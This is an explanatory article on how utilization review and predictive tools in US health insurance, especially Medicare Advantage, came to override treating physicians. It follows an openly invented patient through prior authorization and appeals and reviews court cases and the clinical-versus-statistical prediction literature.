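# How predictions of medical need become rules that override clinicians

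## Who decides whether care is paid for

In utilization review, a payer checks whether a patient needs a treatment enough for the payer to cover it. Private insurers and public programmes in the United States both use it for hospital stays, scans, drugs and rehabilitation. The reviewers work for the payer or a contractor and rarely meet the patient. From the 1970s on, they relied on statistics about what similar patients had received and on written lists of clinical conditions. More recently, they have used software that estimates how much care a particular person will use. These tools began as aids to judgment, but in some programmes their results came to override the decisions of the professionals treating the patient.

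Much of the evidence comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays hospitals, doctors and facilities directly in traditional Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage it pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide the benefits. More than half of beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage plans. In 2026, 95 percent of those members are in plans that require advance approval for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Both figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF.

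### Predicting, recommending and paying

Ruth Dolan, an invented patient, is 81, lives alone and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. Four days after surgery for a broken hip, she still cannot get from bed to chair without a helper. A physical therapist or a piece of software predicts how long it will take before she can manage at home, and her recovery will show whether the prediction was right. Her hospital physician orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility with daily therapy. This order is a recommendation, based on a prediction as well as the physician's judgment of her risks and what she wants. Her plan then applies a contract and the law to her case to decide whether to pay.

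When a Medicare Advantage plan refuses to pay for skilled nursing care, the patient may formally still enter the facility at her own expense. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report on these insurers by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, acknowledges this but adds that a denial often forces a patient to pay out of pocket or forgo the service. The care is expensive, with KFF citing an average traditional Medicare payment of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay in 2023. Few people recovering from surgery can find that sum in a few days, and a facility has little reason to admit someone who may not pay. Refusing to pay for a cheap drug would be much less likely to keep a patient from getting it.

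In a 2023 American Medical Association survey that the Senate staff cite, 78 percent of physicians said that advance approval sometimes led patients to abandon treatment. The association campaigns against advance approval, and the physicians were relying on memory, so the survey is better evidence that patients abandon treatment than of how often they do.

### What each side gains

Payers have a reason to check whether patients still need care, because a longer stay can cost them more. Traditional Medicare pays skilled nursing facilities by the day, for up to 100 days after a hospital stay of at least three days. *Skilled Nursing Facility Services Payment System* (2025) describes the method and comes from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment. Each day's rate is the sum of six components, such as nursing, physical therapy, and room and board. For an urban facility,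 the 2026 base rates add up to about $524 a day, before adjustments for local wages, the patient's condition and the day of the stay. From day 21, the patient owes a daily copayment, which was $209.50 in 2025.

Those days are profitable. Freestanding facilities kept 24.4 percent of their traditional Medicare payments after costs in 2024 (MedPAC 2025). For-profit facilities kept 27.2 percent and nonprofits 10.8 percent. A facility therefore gains from a longer stay whether or not the patient does. MedPAC's *Medicare beneficiaries in nursing homes* (2025) also describes a financial incentive for nursing homes to send long-term residents to hospital, because the residents then qualify for Medicare-covered skilled care.

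Medicare Advantage reverses the incentive because the plan receives the same monthly amount however much care Mrs. Dolan uses, so it keeps the money it would have spent on each day it refuses. The Senate staff calculated from 2022 Medicare data that a skilled nursing stay cost about $14,650 on average, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Plans negotiate their own prices, so the gap for any one insurer may differ. In a 2019 presentation that the subcommittee obtained, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, reported saving more than $660 million in a single year by denying requests for inpatient facilities. According to a 2022 presentation, the company shelved a plan to require fewer approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward."

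A plan saves money by refusing care that would do no good as well as care that would help, so savings on this scale do not show that the denials were wrong. CMS (2023), the agency that runs Medicare, says advance approval is meant to establish medical necessity, reduce unnecessary services and contain costs. A plan also has a financial reason not to refuse too much, because it pays the hospital bill if Mrs. Dolan falls at home. Still, the federal health department's inspector general found that for-profit plans were more likely than nonprofit ones to deny skilled nursing admissions, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. The inspector general took this as a sign that money may drive part of the difference. The two kinds of plan could also differ in their members, so the comparison is only suggestive.

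### Necessity, norms and estimates

Medical necessity is the legal or contractual test that care must meet for the payer to cover it. Medicare's general test, as given in CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services*, is that care must be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury. That wording is too broad to decide much, so more specific rules supplement it. For a skilled nursing stay to be covered, Mrs. Dolan must need daily nursing or therapy that requires a licensed nurse or qualified therapist. She does not have to be getting better. *Resident Advocacy During Medicare Advantage Appeals*, from AAPACN, an association of post-acute care nurses, stresses that care can qualify if it maintains a patient's function or slows a decline.

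When a payer reviews care matters as much as the test it applies. Prior authorization is a review that a request must pass before care begins. Continued-stay review, which insurers often call concurrent review, takes place while the patient is in the facility and determines whether the payer will cover more days. Retrospective review takes place after the care, so the dispute is over the bill. Traditional Medicare relies mostly on retrospective review, while Medicare Advantage plans rely heavily on the other two.

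To apply the test, reviewers may use four things that are easy to confuse. One is a norm, which describes what similar patients received. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines it as "a pattern of performance" typical for a specified group. Suppose patients like Mrs. Dolan stayed 17 days on average. That average describes other people and reflects whatever shaped their stays, including a copayment that gives families a reason to leave by day 20.

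A criterion is a condition that the individual patient must meet, such as a need for daily therapy. Health professionals write criteria from their expertise and the medical literature, and vendors sell large collections called criteria sets, the best known of which are InterQual and MCG. Whether Mrs. Dolan's record meets a criterion does not depend on what the average patient did.

A prediction is an estimate about a particular patient. Software trained on past stays might predict that she will stay 16 days. This is an estimate of how much care she will use, which can differ from how much she needs if past patients left early because of cost or stayed late because the facility profited. A decision rule attaches a consequence to the estimate, such as paying through day 16 and then stopping.

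Norms of care and predictions of need can both become rules. A regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile requires Quality Improvement Organizations, which review Medicare care under contract with CMS, to write criteria "based upon typical patterns of practice" in their area or else use national ones. The norm becomes a criterion, and a patient who needs more care than is typical has to justify it. This change is harder to see with predictions. If a plan stops paying on day 16 because that is the predicted discharge day, most patients will leave at about that time, and the forecast will look accurate in the record.

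The central question is when an estimate stops being advice. A nurse can read an estimate of "16 days" and set it aside if the therapist's notes suggest a different figure. The same estimate can also fix the date on which coverage ends. In between, the advice is binding in practice because staff may formally reject it but almost never do, owing to targets, workload or the consequences of disagreeing.

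### One request, from the order to the courts

Mrs. Dolan's physician writes the order, and a hospital discharge planner sends it to the plan with her surgical notes and therapy assessments, through an online portal or by fax. The plan may have a contractor handle the request. In June 2024 one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of all skilled nursing requests across the 19 insurers examined in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group and makes nH Predict, a tool that estimates patients' care needs.

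A nurse reviewer first compares the patient's history, the physician's recommendation and the clinical notes with the criteria, which she must apply in a fixed order. Centene, a large insurer, directs its Medicare reviewers to start with federal law and Medicare's own coverage rules and to turn to other criteria only where those are incomplete. Memorial Hermann Health Plan's *Medical Necessity Determinations* likewise places InterQual below Medicare's rules. The nurse approves the stay if the file meets the criteria and refers the case to a higher-level reviewer if she has doubts.

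The next reader is a medical director, a physician whom the plan employs or contracts with. Under the federal rule in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, a licensed physician or other suitable professional who knows Medicare's coverage criteria must review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary. The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers told the Senate subcommittee that their automated tools can only approve requests and that physicians make the final denials. The medical director reads the file and may telephone the hospital physician, but does not examine Mrs. Dolan. The director concludes that home visits from nurses and therapists would be enough.

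Since January 2024, a plan has not been able to base that conclusion on cost alone. It may refuse to cover care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care in that setting. To refuse coverage, the medical director therefore has to find that Mrs. Dolan does not need daily skilled care, and her own physician believes she does.

The plan has seven days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. The law firm McDermott's *CMS Final Rule Impacts Payers’ Approval and Denial Practices* explains the rule that halved the limit for standard requests and took effect in 2026. The denial letter must inform Mrs. Dolan of her right to appeal. The plan's opinion is now a legal decision, "binding on all parties" unless someone has it reconsidered or reopened, under the regulation in FindLaw's *Effect of an organization determination*.

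She can then appeal through five levels. The deadlines and 2026 dollar thresholds below come from CMS's *Medicare Managed Care* flow chart, and the account of the judge's hearing follows C2C Innovative Solutions' *Medicare Appeals and Your Rights*.

| Level | Who decides | What they look at | Time limit for care not yet given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | A physician at the plan who had no part in the denial | The file, plus anything the patient or her physician adds | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
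| 2. Independent Review Entity | Reviewers at a company that CMS hires | The plan's file, against Medicare's coverage rules | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| 3. Hearing (at least $200 in dispute) | An administrative law judge | The case file and what people tell the judge at the hearing | None |
| 4. Medicare Appeals Council | The council's adjudicators | The judge's decision and the record | None |
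| 5. Federal court (at least $1,960 in dispute) | A federal district judge | The record of the earlier levels | None |

Mrs. Dolan or her physician has to request the first appeal. If the plan upholds its denial or misses the deadline, the case goes to the second level automatically. LeadingAge's *CMS Shifts MA Plan IRE Contractor from Maximus with May 1 Start* (2026) reported that C2C Innovative Solutions replaced Maximus at that level on 1 May 2026. A loss there hurts the plan's star ratings, the quality scores that CMS publishes. KFF suggests that some plans may for this reason reverse denials at the first level to keep cases from reaching the second. If so, a reversal is not always an admission that the denial was a mistake.

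KFF reports that an initial denial delayed the requested post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many members owe a share of the hospital's charge for each extra day in the hospital. A judge can decide months later who pays for the stay, but by then it is too late to provide therapy the patient needed in the week after surgery.

Suppose the plan reverses its decision and Mrs. Dolan enters the facility. The plan then begins continued-stay review, in which it approves a block of days, reads the facility's updates and decides whether to approve more. On day 14 the facility gives her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage stating that coverage ends on day 16. She must receive the notice at least two calendar days before coverage ends. Under Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Post-acute care* instructions, for example, the insurer completes the notice and the facility delivers it.

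This time she appeals directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, not to the plan. She receives the detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if she appeals, according to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC* guidance. The reviewers read the facility's records and generally decide before the date coverage is due to end. If they side with the plan and she stays on, she pays for the days after that date. If they side with her, the plan can issue another notice, but it must explain what has changed in her condition.

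A predicted length of stay can most easily become an end date at this stage. AAPACN reports that Acentra Health, one of the two organisations that hear these appeals, raised concerns about repeated notices and the possible use of generalized timelines instead of a review of the resident's current condition. Acentra sees only the stays that someone appeals, so its concerns don't show how common the problem is.

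## How review rules took authority from treating physicians, 1970s to 2010s

After the Second World War, American health insurers paid for whatever the treating physician recommended. *Medical Necessity in Private Health Plans* (Rosenbaum, Kamoie and colleagues, 2003) describes how, as costs rose, public insurers and then private ones began to judge those recommendations themselves, at first after the care was given and later before or during it. Over some forty years, the power to overrule a physician passed from colleagues in the same hospital to people who worked for the payer.

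### Physicians reviewing physicians

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it required each participating hospital to have a utilization review committee with at least two physicians on it. These physicians had to give the attending physician a chance to consult with them before finding that a patient no longer needed hospital care. After such a finding, Medicare soon stopped paying. The California Court of Appeal recalled in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986) that medical staffs generally controlled such reviews, which were meant to counter the financial incentive to provide too much care. Only colleagues could overrule the attending physician, and they might want the same leniency for their own patients and worked in a hospital that did not want empty beds.

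In 1972 Congress moved some of this power outside the hospital by creating Professional Standards Review Organizations (PSROs), nonprofit groups of local physicians that reviewed care under Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. A PSRO could refuse payment for a hospital stay or leave the review to a hospital committee it trusted. Treating physicians could now be overruled by a physician they didn't know, though still one from the area. In 1982 Congress voted to replace the PSROs with Peer Review Organizations, whose contracts with Medicare included numerical targets for reducing unnecessary admissions. These later became the Quality Improvement Organizations, one of which hears Mrs. Dolan's appeal when her nursing coverage is about to end.

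A PSRO could not examine every day of every stay, so reviewers commonly used length-of-stay percentiles, taken from tables of past hospital discharges, to choose which days to question. Suppose half of the patients of Mrs. Dolan's age with a broken hip had left by day 14. Day 14 is then the 50th percentile, and a reviewer might open her chart on that day to ask why she was still there. Reaching day 14 did not by itself lead to a denial, but about half of all such patients would reach it, and their physicians would have to justify stays that might be ordinary. Because the tables reflected local habits, physicians in areas where patients usually stayed longer faced later checkpoints.

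Private payers soon wanted the same service. In 1977, the tractor maker Deere & Company began paying PSROs to review its employees' hospital care, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989). One PSRO reviewed the cases itself, and another delegated them to hospitals, whose results lagged at first. Among Blue Cross insurance plans, the share with continued-stay review rose from 52 percent in 1980 to 90 percent in 1986, and the share that reviewed admissions in advance rose from 28 percent in 1982 to 95 percent in 1986. These figures include plans that reviewed only a small part of their membership, so they show how fast insurers adopted review, not how many patients it affected.

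### The case for checking

Payers had good reasons to doubt that every order was necessary. In 1973 John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that tonsil removal rates in Vermont ranged from 13 per 10,000 people in one hospital area to 151 in another. Illness could hardly differ that much between neighbouring towns, so some physicians had to be wrong. But no one could tell from the figures which ones, and a low rate might mean that children were going without an operation they needed.

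Milliman and Robertson, a Seattle actuarial firm, calculated that 55 percent of Medicare hospital days in the mid-1990s were potentially unnecessary. *Medicare patients stay in hospital too long* reports this calculation and gives a range from 34 percent in Utah to 68 percent in New York and Mississippi. The total deserves some suspicion because the firm measured waste against the most efficient care it could identify and sold guidelines for achieving that efficiency. The differences between states are harder to dismiss because the firm applied the same standard to all of them.

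In *Medical Necessity Review*, published in Psychiatric Times, two medical directors at the insurer Cigna recall that unscrupulous psychiatric hospitals promoted excessive care in the 1980s. They also argue that an insurer's psychiatrist often has records of the patient's earlier admissions and prescriptions, and can suggest treatments or facilities that the treating psychiatrist had not considered. This is a reasonable argument for a second opinion, but a weaker one for letting the reviewer control payment. The directors concede that the relationship between reviewers and treating psychiatrists has tended to be adversarial.

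### Scoring a hospital day

In 1981, Paul Gertman and Joseph Restuccia published the Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol, a tool for judging whether a patient needs to be in the hospital on a given day, which percentiles and other norms cannot show. For each day of a stay, a reviewer checks 27 criteria covering physicians' services, nursing care and the patient's condition. Meeting one criterion is enough to make the day appropriate. A reviewer who thinks the result is wrong can override it in either direction.

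Mrs. Dolan's fourth day after surgery counts as appropriate if she has a high fever or is on an intravenous drip. If she instead takes tablets, has no fever and needs only a simple dressing on her wound, the day counts as inappropriate, even though she cannot get from bed to chair without a helper. The criteria leave out that kind of help because a nursing facility could provide it. The result means that she is in the wrong place, not that she needs no care, and it stays the same even if every nursing facility in town is full.

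The Protocol began as a way to measure hospital use across many records. In *Factors affecting appropriateness of hospital use in Massachusetts* (Restuccia, 1986), reviewers applied it to 8,031 records from 41 hospitals to learn how much use was inappropriate and what factors were associated with it. Occasional scoring errors do little harm in such a study if they are small or cancel out, but they matter much more when the score determines whether a patient's bed is paid for.

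InterQual, a company that began selling criteria in the 1970s, designed them for reviewers. The criteria cover how severe the illness is and how intensive the treatment is. In a simplified example, a patient with pneumonia might qualify because her blood oxygen is low and she is receiving intravenous antibiotics. Once her oxygen recovers and she switches to tablets, she no longer meets the criteria. A nurse could apply the criteria from the chart alone, so the first judgment on a physician's order no longer required another physician.

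By 2001 InterQual's clients included about 2,000 hospitals, hundreds of health plans and the agency that runs Medicare, according to Lippman's *Myth and management in American hospitals*. The company's physician panels set the criteria by consensus but did not specify how many days a patient with each illness should stay. To supply those numbers, PacifiCare, a California insurer with four million members, combined InterQual with data on how long patients actually stayed.

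### Payment by the case

In October 1983, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. Hospitals now lost money on long stays and kept the unspent money from short ones. Physicians still wrote the discharge orders, but administrators had a new reason to press them to discharge patients early. Medicare no longer had to dispute each extra day, and its reviewers focused more on whether the patient should have been admitted. Payers that still paid by the day continued to review length of stay.

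### Wickline and the physician's responsibility

The best-known case about approved hospital days began in California in January 1977, when Lois Wickline, a woman in her forties, had part of an artery replaced with a synthetic graft. Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, had approved the surgery and ten days in hospital. After a clot and two further operations, her surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, wanted her to stay eight days beyond those ten.

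Medi-Cal's nurse could approve the request but not refuse or shorten it. She thought eight days was too long and telephoned one of the physicians the state employed to decide such cases. He approved four days without first seeing the form. He later testified that the form contained nothing about the patient's temperature, diet or bowels, so he presumed that all three were satisfactory. These had little to do with the circulation in her leg. The space for his reasons was blank, and by the time of the trial he could not remember them.

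Wickline went home on 21 January, protesting. She returned nine days later with a clotted, infected leg, which Polonsky had to amputate, first below and then above the knee. He testified that she would have kept the leg if she had stayed for the eight days. Another of her physicians saw no direct connection between the discharge and the amputation.

A jury awarded Lois Wickline $500,000, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict. All three of her physicians had known that they could telephone Medi-Cal to ask for more time in hospital, and none did. The judges held that a physician who accepts a payer's limit without protest "cannot avoid his ultimate responsibility for his patient's care." Polonsky, one of the three, had believed that Medi-Cal had the power to decide when a patient must leave. The judges accepted that the programme intimidated him but not that it left him powerless. In their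 view, Medi-Cal had not overridden his judgment, because he never asked it for more time.

Under the ruling, the state decided how many days it would pay for, while the physician was responsible for the discharge. A physician who wanted more days had to challenge the limit himself, because Medi-Cal's reviewers did not call treating physicians, which their supervisor attributed to workload. In this case the four-day limit was binding in practice, although the physician could have disputed it. Still, the facts don't show that the surgeon, Polonsky, was forced to discharge a patient in obvious danger. He testified that her leg did not appear to be at risk on the day she left, and that he would have tried to keep her, even at his own expense, if she had been critical or getting worse.

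*Legal Implications of Utilization Review*, a paper by the lawyer Helvestine that the Institute of Medicine published in 1989, treats *Wickline* as a precedent against holding reviewers liable. Under the ruling, payers could still be liable if they arbitrarily ignored or overrode a physician's appeal. California's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *High Court to Rule on Claim That State Forced Amputation* that the state's hospital and medical associations were backing Wickline. The court later dismissed its review, so the ruling stood.

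After John Sarchett's three-day hospital stay, Blue Shield refused to cover it. In *Sarchett v. Blue Shield* (1987), the same court rejected his argument that his physician should have the last word on medical necessity. Helvestine explains that the court allowed insurers to review necessity even if the policy does not mention such a review. The judges expected insurers to reverse physicians only rarely, because courts resolve doubts about a policy in the patient's favour.

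Insurers then wrote broader definitions of medical necessity into their contracts. By 2003 only a little over a third of states had any regulatory definition, so the insurer's wording usually governed. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that an insurer could refuse a treatment that met professional standards if it judged another more efficient. The managed-care executives they interviewed saw their job as deciding whether the treatment fell within the benefits the employer had bought, not as overruling the physician's medical opinion.

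### Milliman and Robertson's goal stays

From 1990, Milliman and Robertson sold insurers guidelines that specified the length of hospital stays, which InterQual had left out. The guidelines came from Richard Doyle, a physician who in the 1980s had informally asked colleagues how they would treat an uncomplicated hospital patient and how fast they expected that patient to recover. According to Lippman, this work started as an attempt to cope with Medicare's payment by diagnosis. By 2001, the firm was licensing its guidelines to insurers covering close to 100 million Americans (Lowes 2001, *Hospital-stay guidelines*).

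The firm called its figure a "goal length of stay". In Relias Media's *Milliman & Robertson enhances products*, it defined the goal as the stay possible for a patient who has no complications and recovers optimally, and warned readers not to treat it as an average or apply it to every patient. Meeting the goal also depended on the hospital being able to run scans at the weekend and the town having enough home nurses.

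For heart failure, the goal was discharge on the first or second day. On day one, the patient had tests, oxygen and intravenous drugs. By day two, the fluid had cleared from the lungs, and the patient changed to tablets and went home. A "day" was a stage of recovery, not 24 hours, so a patient whose lungs had not cleared after two nights was still on day one. Without that definition, the guideline would be a deadline rather than a set of criteria that depends on the patient's progress.

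Solucient, a company that collected hospital data, found that only 8.2 percent of adult heart failure cases met the guideline and that the national average stay was 5.5 days. Children with some illnesses also stayed much longer than the goals. The company, then named HCIA-Sachs, compared the goals with more than 3.5 million paediatric cases from 1998, and California Healthline's *HMO SUITS* reported that children with bacterial meningitis stayed 8.5 days on average, against a goal of three. That average included complicated cases, which the guideline excluded, but Lippman reports that two-thirds of the uncomplicated stays also exceeded the goals.

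Other comparisons had more mixed results. In Pennsylvania from 1996 to 1998, the share of children who stayed longer than the goal ranged from 25 percent for pneumonia to 84 percent for meningitis. For some conditions, the typical child left sooner than the goal. *Inpatient care for uncomplicated bronchiolitis* (2001) found that infants with bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, stayed an average of 2.8 days, and that no hospital in the study met the one-day goal.

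James Schibanoff, the guidelines' editor, said critics were comparing apples and oranges. He likened the goal to getting an A in a course, and said that about 45 percent of child patients in California and Washington achieved it. That is a fair defence of a target, but a payer that stopped paying at the goal would cut off the other 55 percent of children, many of whom would be recovering normally.

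Some payers treated the length-of-stay goals as fixed limits. New York hospitals told their trade association that health plan nurses read a "day" as 24 hours, and a former Milliman employee told Lowes that companies wanting to cut hospital use "used the numbers as hard-and-fast." Other plans telephoned the attending physician when they were unsure. In *Hospital Length of Stay (LOS) Procedures; Denials and UM Appeals* (Salberg, 2000), New Jersey's regulator cited a significant number of complaints about how insurers approved extra days and denied others. Milliman warned in its preface against using the guidelines as the sole basis for a denial. Schibanoff replied, "What other industry does that?" when Lippman asked whether the firm should step in if an insurer misused them.

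Thomas Cleary, a specialist in children's infections at the University of Texas, reviewed drafts of the 1998 paediatric volume and wrote "Rarely appropriate" beside the three-day goal for meningitis. He also warned that insurers would use the ordinary meaning of "day" to refuse care. The firm published the goal and listed him as a contributor, and he sued. Robert Yetman, the colleague who led the project, said he had thought Cleary was worried about misuse of the guidelines, not the guidelines themselves.

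Little evidence supported the length-of-stay goals. For chronic lung disease, the firm cited a medical society's standards to support a two-day goal, but the committee that wrote those standards had found too little data to set any number of days. The longer stays physicians ordered often had no better support. Lee Newcomer, a former UnitedHealth executive, told Lowes that 80 percent of medical practice lacked scientific backing. If he was right, neither side could prove its number, and the payer's number prevailed because the payer held the money. An actuary on a 1998 panel with Schibanoff acknowledged the limits of the profession, saying "We're great at the averages" (Society of Actuaries 1999).

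### Batas v. Prudential

Musette Batas and Nancy Vogel challenged Milliman and Robertson's guidelines in court. Prudential, which ran their health plans, had agreed in February 1992 to use them. In its contract with Batas, Prudential had promised to judge necessity by the "prevailing opinion" in the relevant medical specialty. The two women argued that the guidelines, written for an actuarial firm, did not represent that opinion and that unqualified staff were applying them. Neither claimed physical harm or extra expense, so they asked for their premiums back.

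In *Batas v. Prudential Insurance Company of America* (2001), the New York Appellate Division let two women's contract claim go forward. In *Batas v Prudential Insurance Co. of America* (2004), Judge Herman Cahn of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, ruled that the women could not sue on behalf of Prudential's members nationwide. He reasoned that even if the method was faulty, each member would still have to show that the care Prudential refused was medically necessary. He also found that Prudential might rely predominantly on the guidelines but did not rely on them exclusively, and that a physician had apparently reviewed both women's cases.

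Cahn did allow one group to sue together, the members of a Lutheran church's employee plan. They claimed that Prudential had no right to require its own approval once a network physician had authorised the care. The court could decide that claim without examining individual charts. Cahn thought a legislature or regulator should make any general rule about guidelines. Guidelines that affected thousands of decisions were therefore hard to contest except one patient at a time.

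### Medicare's unwritten rules

In traditional Medicare, the private companies that processed nursing facility claims sometimes followed rules that did not appear in any regulation. *Fox v. Bowen* was a class action over these companies' refusal to cover physical therapy for nursing facility patients. In 1986, a federal court in Connecticut found that the companies were using "rules of thumb", or presumptions about whole categories of patients, when Medicare law required them to assess each person's need.

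For decades, Medicare's contractors often refused to cover nursing and therapy for people who were not expected to get better, a practice that patients' lawyers called the "improvement standard". Medicare's regulations did not require improvement. Glenda Jimmo, a Vermont woman with several chronic illnesses, became the lead plaintiff in a class action in 2011, and a judge approved the settlement of *Jimmo v. Sebelius* in January 2013. The government denied ever having had an improvement standard, but it agreed to revise its manuals, instruct its contractors and review denied claims again. In 2017 the judge found that its efforts to explain the change had been inadequate and ordered it to publish a corrective statement.

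Unlike the nationwide group in *Batas*, these patients could proceed together because they were challenging the presumption itself. They wanted proper assessments, which a court could order without deciding who would pass. But they first had to infer the rule from a pattern of denials, since no one had written it down. The written regulation did not protect patients from the habit of the people applying it. For someone like Mrs. Dolan, whose progress may stall before she can live alone, that habit could end coverage when she most needed help to keep what she had regained.

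### The backlash and the return of prior authorization

Public anger focused on childbirth. By 1995 many insurers expected mothers to leave hospital 24 hours after an uncomplicated delivery (Geisel 1995, *Maternity stay backlash grows*), which was also Milliman and Robertson's guideline. Senators Bill Bradley and Nancy Kassebaum proposed a federal minimum stay. A briefing held by the Alaska Legislature records support for the proposal from the American Medical Association and the professional bodies for obstetricians and paediatricians. Opponents included employers, but also the American College of Nurse-Midwives and the National Association of Childbearing Centers.

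A 1996 federal law requires insurers that cover childbirth to pay for at least 48 hours in hospital after a vaginal delivery and 96 after a caesarean. The attending clinician does not need the insurer's permission for those hours and may discharge the mother earlier after consulting her. Congress had responded to insurers' fixed limits with a fixed minimum, but it let the clinician, not the insurer, depart from that minimum, and it applied this protection only to childbirth.

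In November 1999 UnitedHealthcare voluntarily went further, announcing that its medical directors would stop overruling treating physicians on medical necessity. Archelle Georgiou, its former chief medical officer, later explained the decision in the trade magazine Managed Care. The company was refusing about 1 percent of requests for care in facilities and spending $108 million a year on salaries for the staff who handled the requests. It also relied on a 1995 trial of utilization review. A refusal rate that low could mean that review was pointless, or that physicians had stopped requesting what they expected the insurer to refuse.

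United kept other forms of review, moved many of its clinicians into coordinating patients' care, and invested in predictive models. Other insurers loosened their controls too, and by May 2000 the organisers of a session in the Society of Actuaries' *New Frontiers in Management* (2000) were questioning whether traditional methods of managing medical costs still deserved the same investment. Milliman's guideline business was losing money. Robert Bruckman, a consultant who had written some of Milliman's criteria, told Lowes in 2001 that he predicted insurers would not tighten up again "until costs get out of hand."

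By 2012 insurers, including United, were tightening prior authorization again. Georgiou, a critic of the reversal, thought the method had returned partly because its savings were easy to count. An insurer that refused a hip replacement could record four hospital days and about $22,000 saved, but there was no accepted way to price a blood clot that good follow-up care had prevented. United's 2012 guide applied the same advance-notice requirements, covering 31 categories of service, to all physicians and hospitals, although the company said better data now allowed it to aim prior authorization "surgically" at physicians whose practice was outside the norm.

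## When a statistical rule should beat a professional's judgment

Payers who let a rule overrule a physician can draw on decades of research in psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts mentally. In statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a formula or table combines the facts, so everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

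### Formulas against professionals

The professionals in these studies often had more information than the formula used. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted college students' first-year grades from an aptitude test, the high school record, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude test and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

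In another study, by Einhorn in 1972, pathologists noticed features that mattered but combined them badly, which helps explain the pattern. They rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

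Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a wider readership in the journal *Science* in 1989. In a later chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), they suggest that the formula does better mainly because so much of what happens to people is unpredictable. Many statistical models are designed to allow for that noise, but people judge poorly when there is a lot of it. People also rely on mental shortcuts that can mislead them, many of which do not affect a formula. When researchers split professionals' judgments into a part that a simple weighted sum could reproduce and a remainder that might reflect intuition, only the reproducible part was related to what happened.

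Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies that compared formulas with professionals in predicting health and human behaviour. They counted one method as better only if the gap was about as large as 60 percent correct against 50. The formula did better in 64 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the two roughly tied in the other 64. The eight had nothing obvious in common, and the professionals' experience and training made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues' full account, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

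Statistical rules seem to have a smaller advantage in medicine. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts of patients' outcomes with those of models. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who does not, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The median was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 25 percent favoured the models and 28 percent the clinicians. The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration, which is good when, for example, about 30 percent of patients given a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Nearly all 41 studies had a high risk of bias, so these figures are weak evidence for either side.

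Dawes and colleagues noticed that the cases in which professionals predicted better than statistical rules tended to be medical. In one, a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a standard scoring system did. The specialist had taken the patients' histories and examined them, so he could have seen things that the score left out. A later version of the scoring system did better than such judgments. In coverage decisions, the treating physician has examined the patient and the payer's medical director reads a file, so the research is a stronger argument for replacing the director's unaided judgment with a formula than for overruling the physician.

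### Overrides and the broken leg

Dawes and colleagues found only a few tests of letting professionals correct a good formula, and in those the professionals did worse than the formula alone. In one, clinicians used a personality test to tell neurosis from psychosis. They had a simple rule that was right 70 percent of the time, but their own judgments were less accurate. In another, people guessed which baseball players had won an award after learning that the player on the higher-finishing team won 70 percent of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

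Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to explain why professionals who override a formula are usually wrong. Suppose a formula and a physician each answer yes or no for 100 patients and agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the physician were right on more than ten of the 20, she would beat the formula overall. Since professionals rarely beat formulas overall, most of their departures must be mistakes. They tend not to notice because they remember the errors they caught but not the ones they introduced.

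Meehl allowed for exceptions in a famous example. A formula gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would rightly drop the prediction, because the cast is plain to see and its effect on walking is indisputable. Few of the reasons professionals give for an exception are as easy to observe or as certain in their effect.

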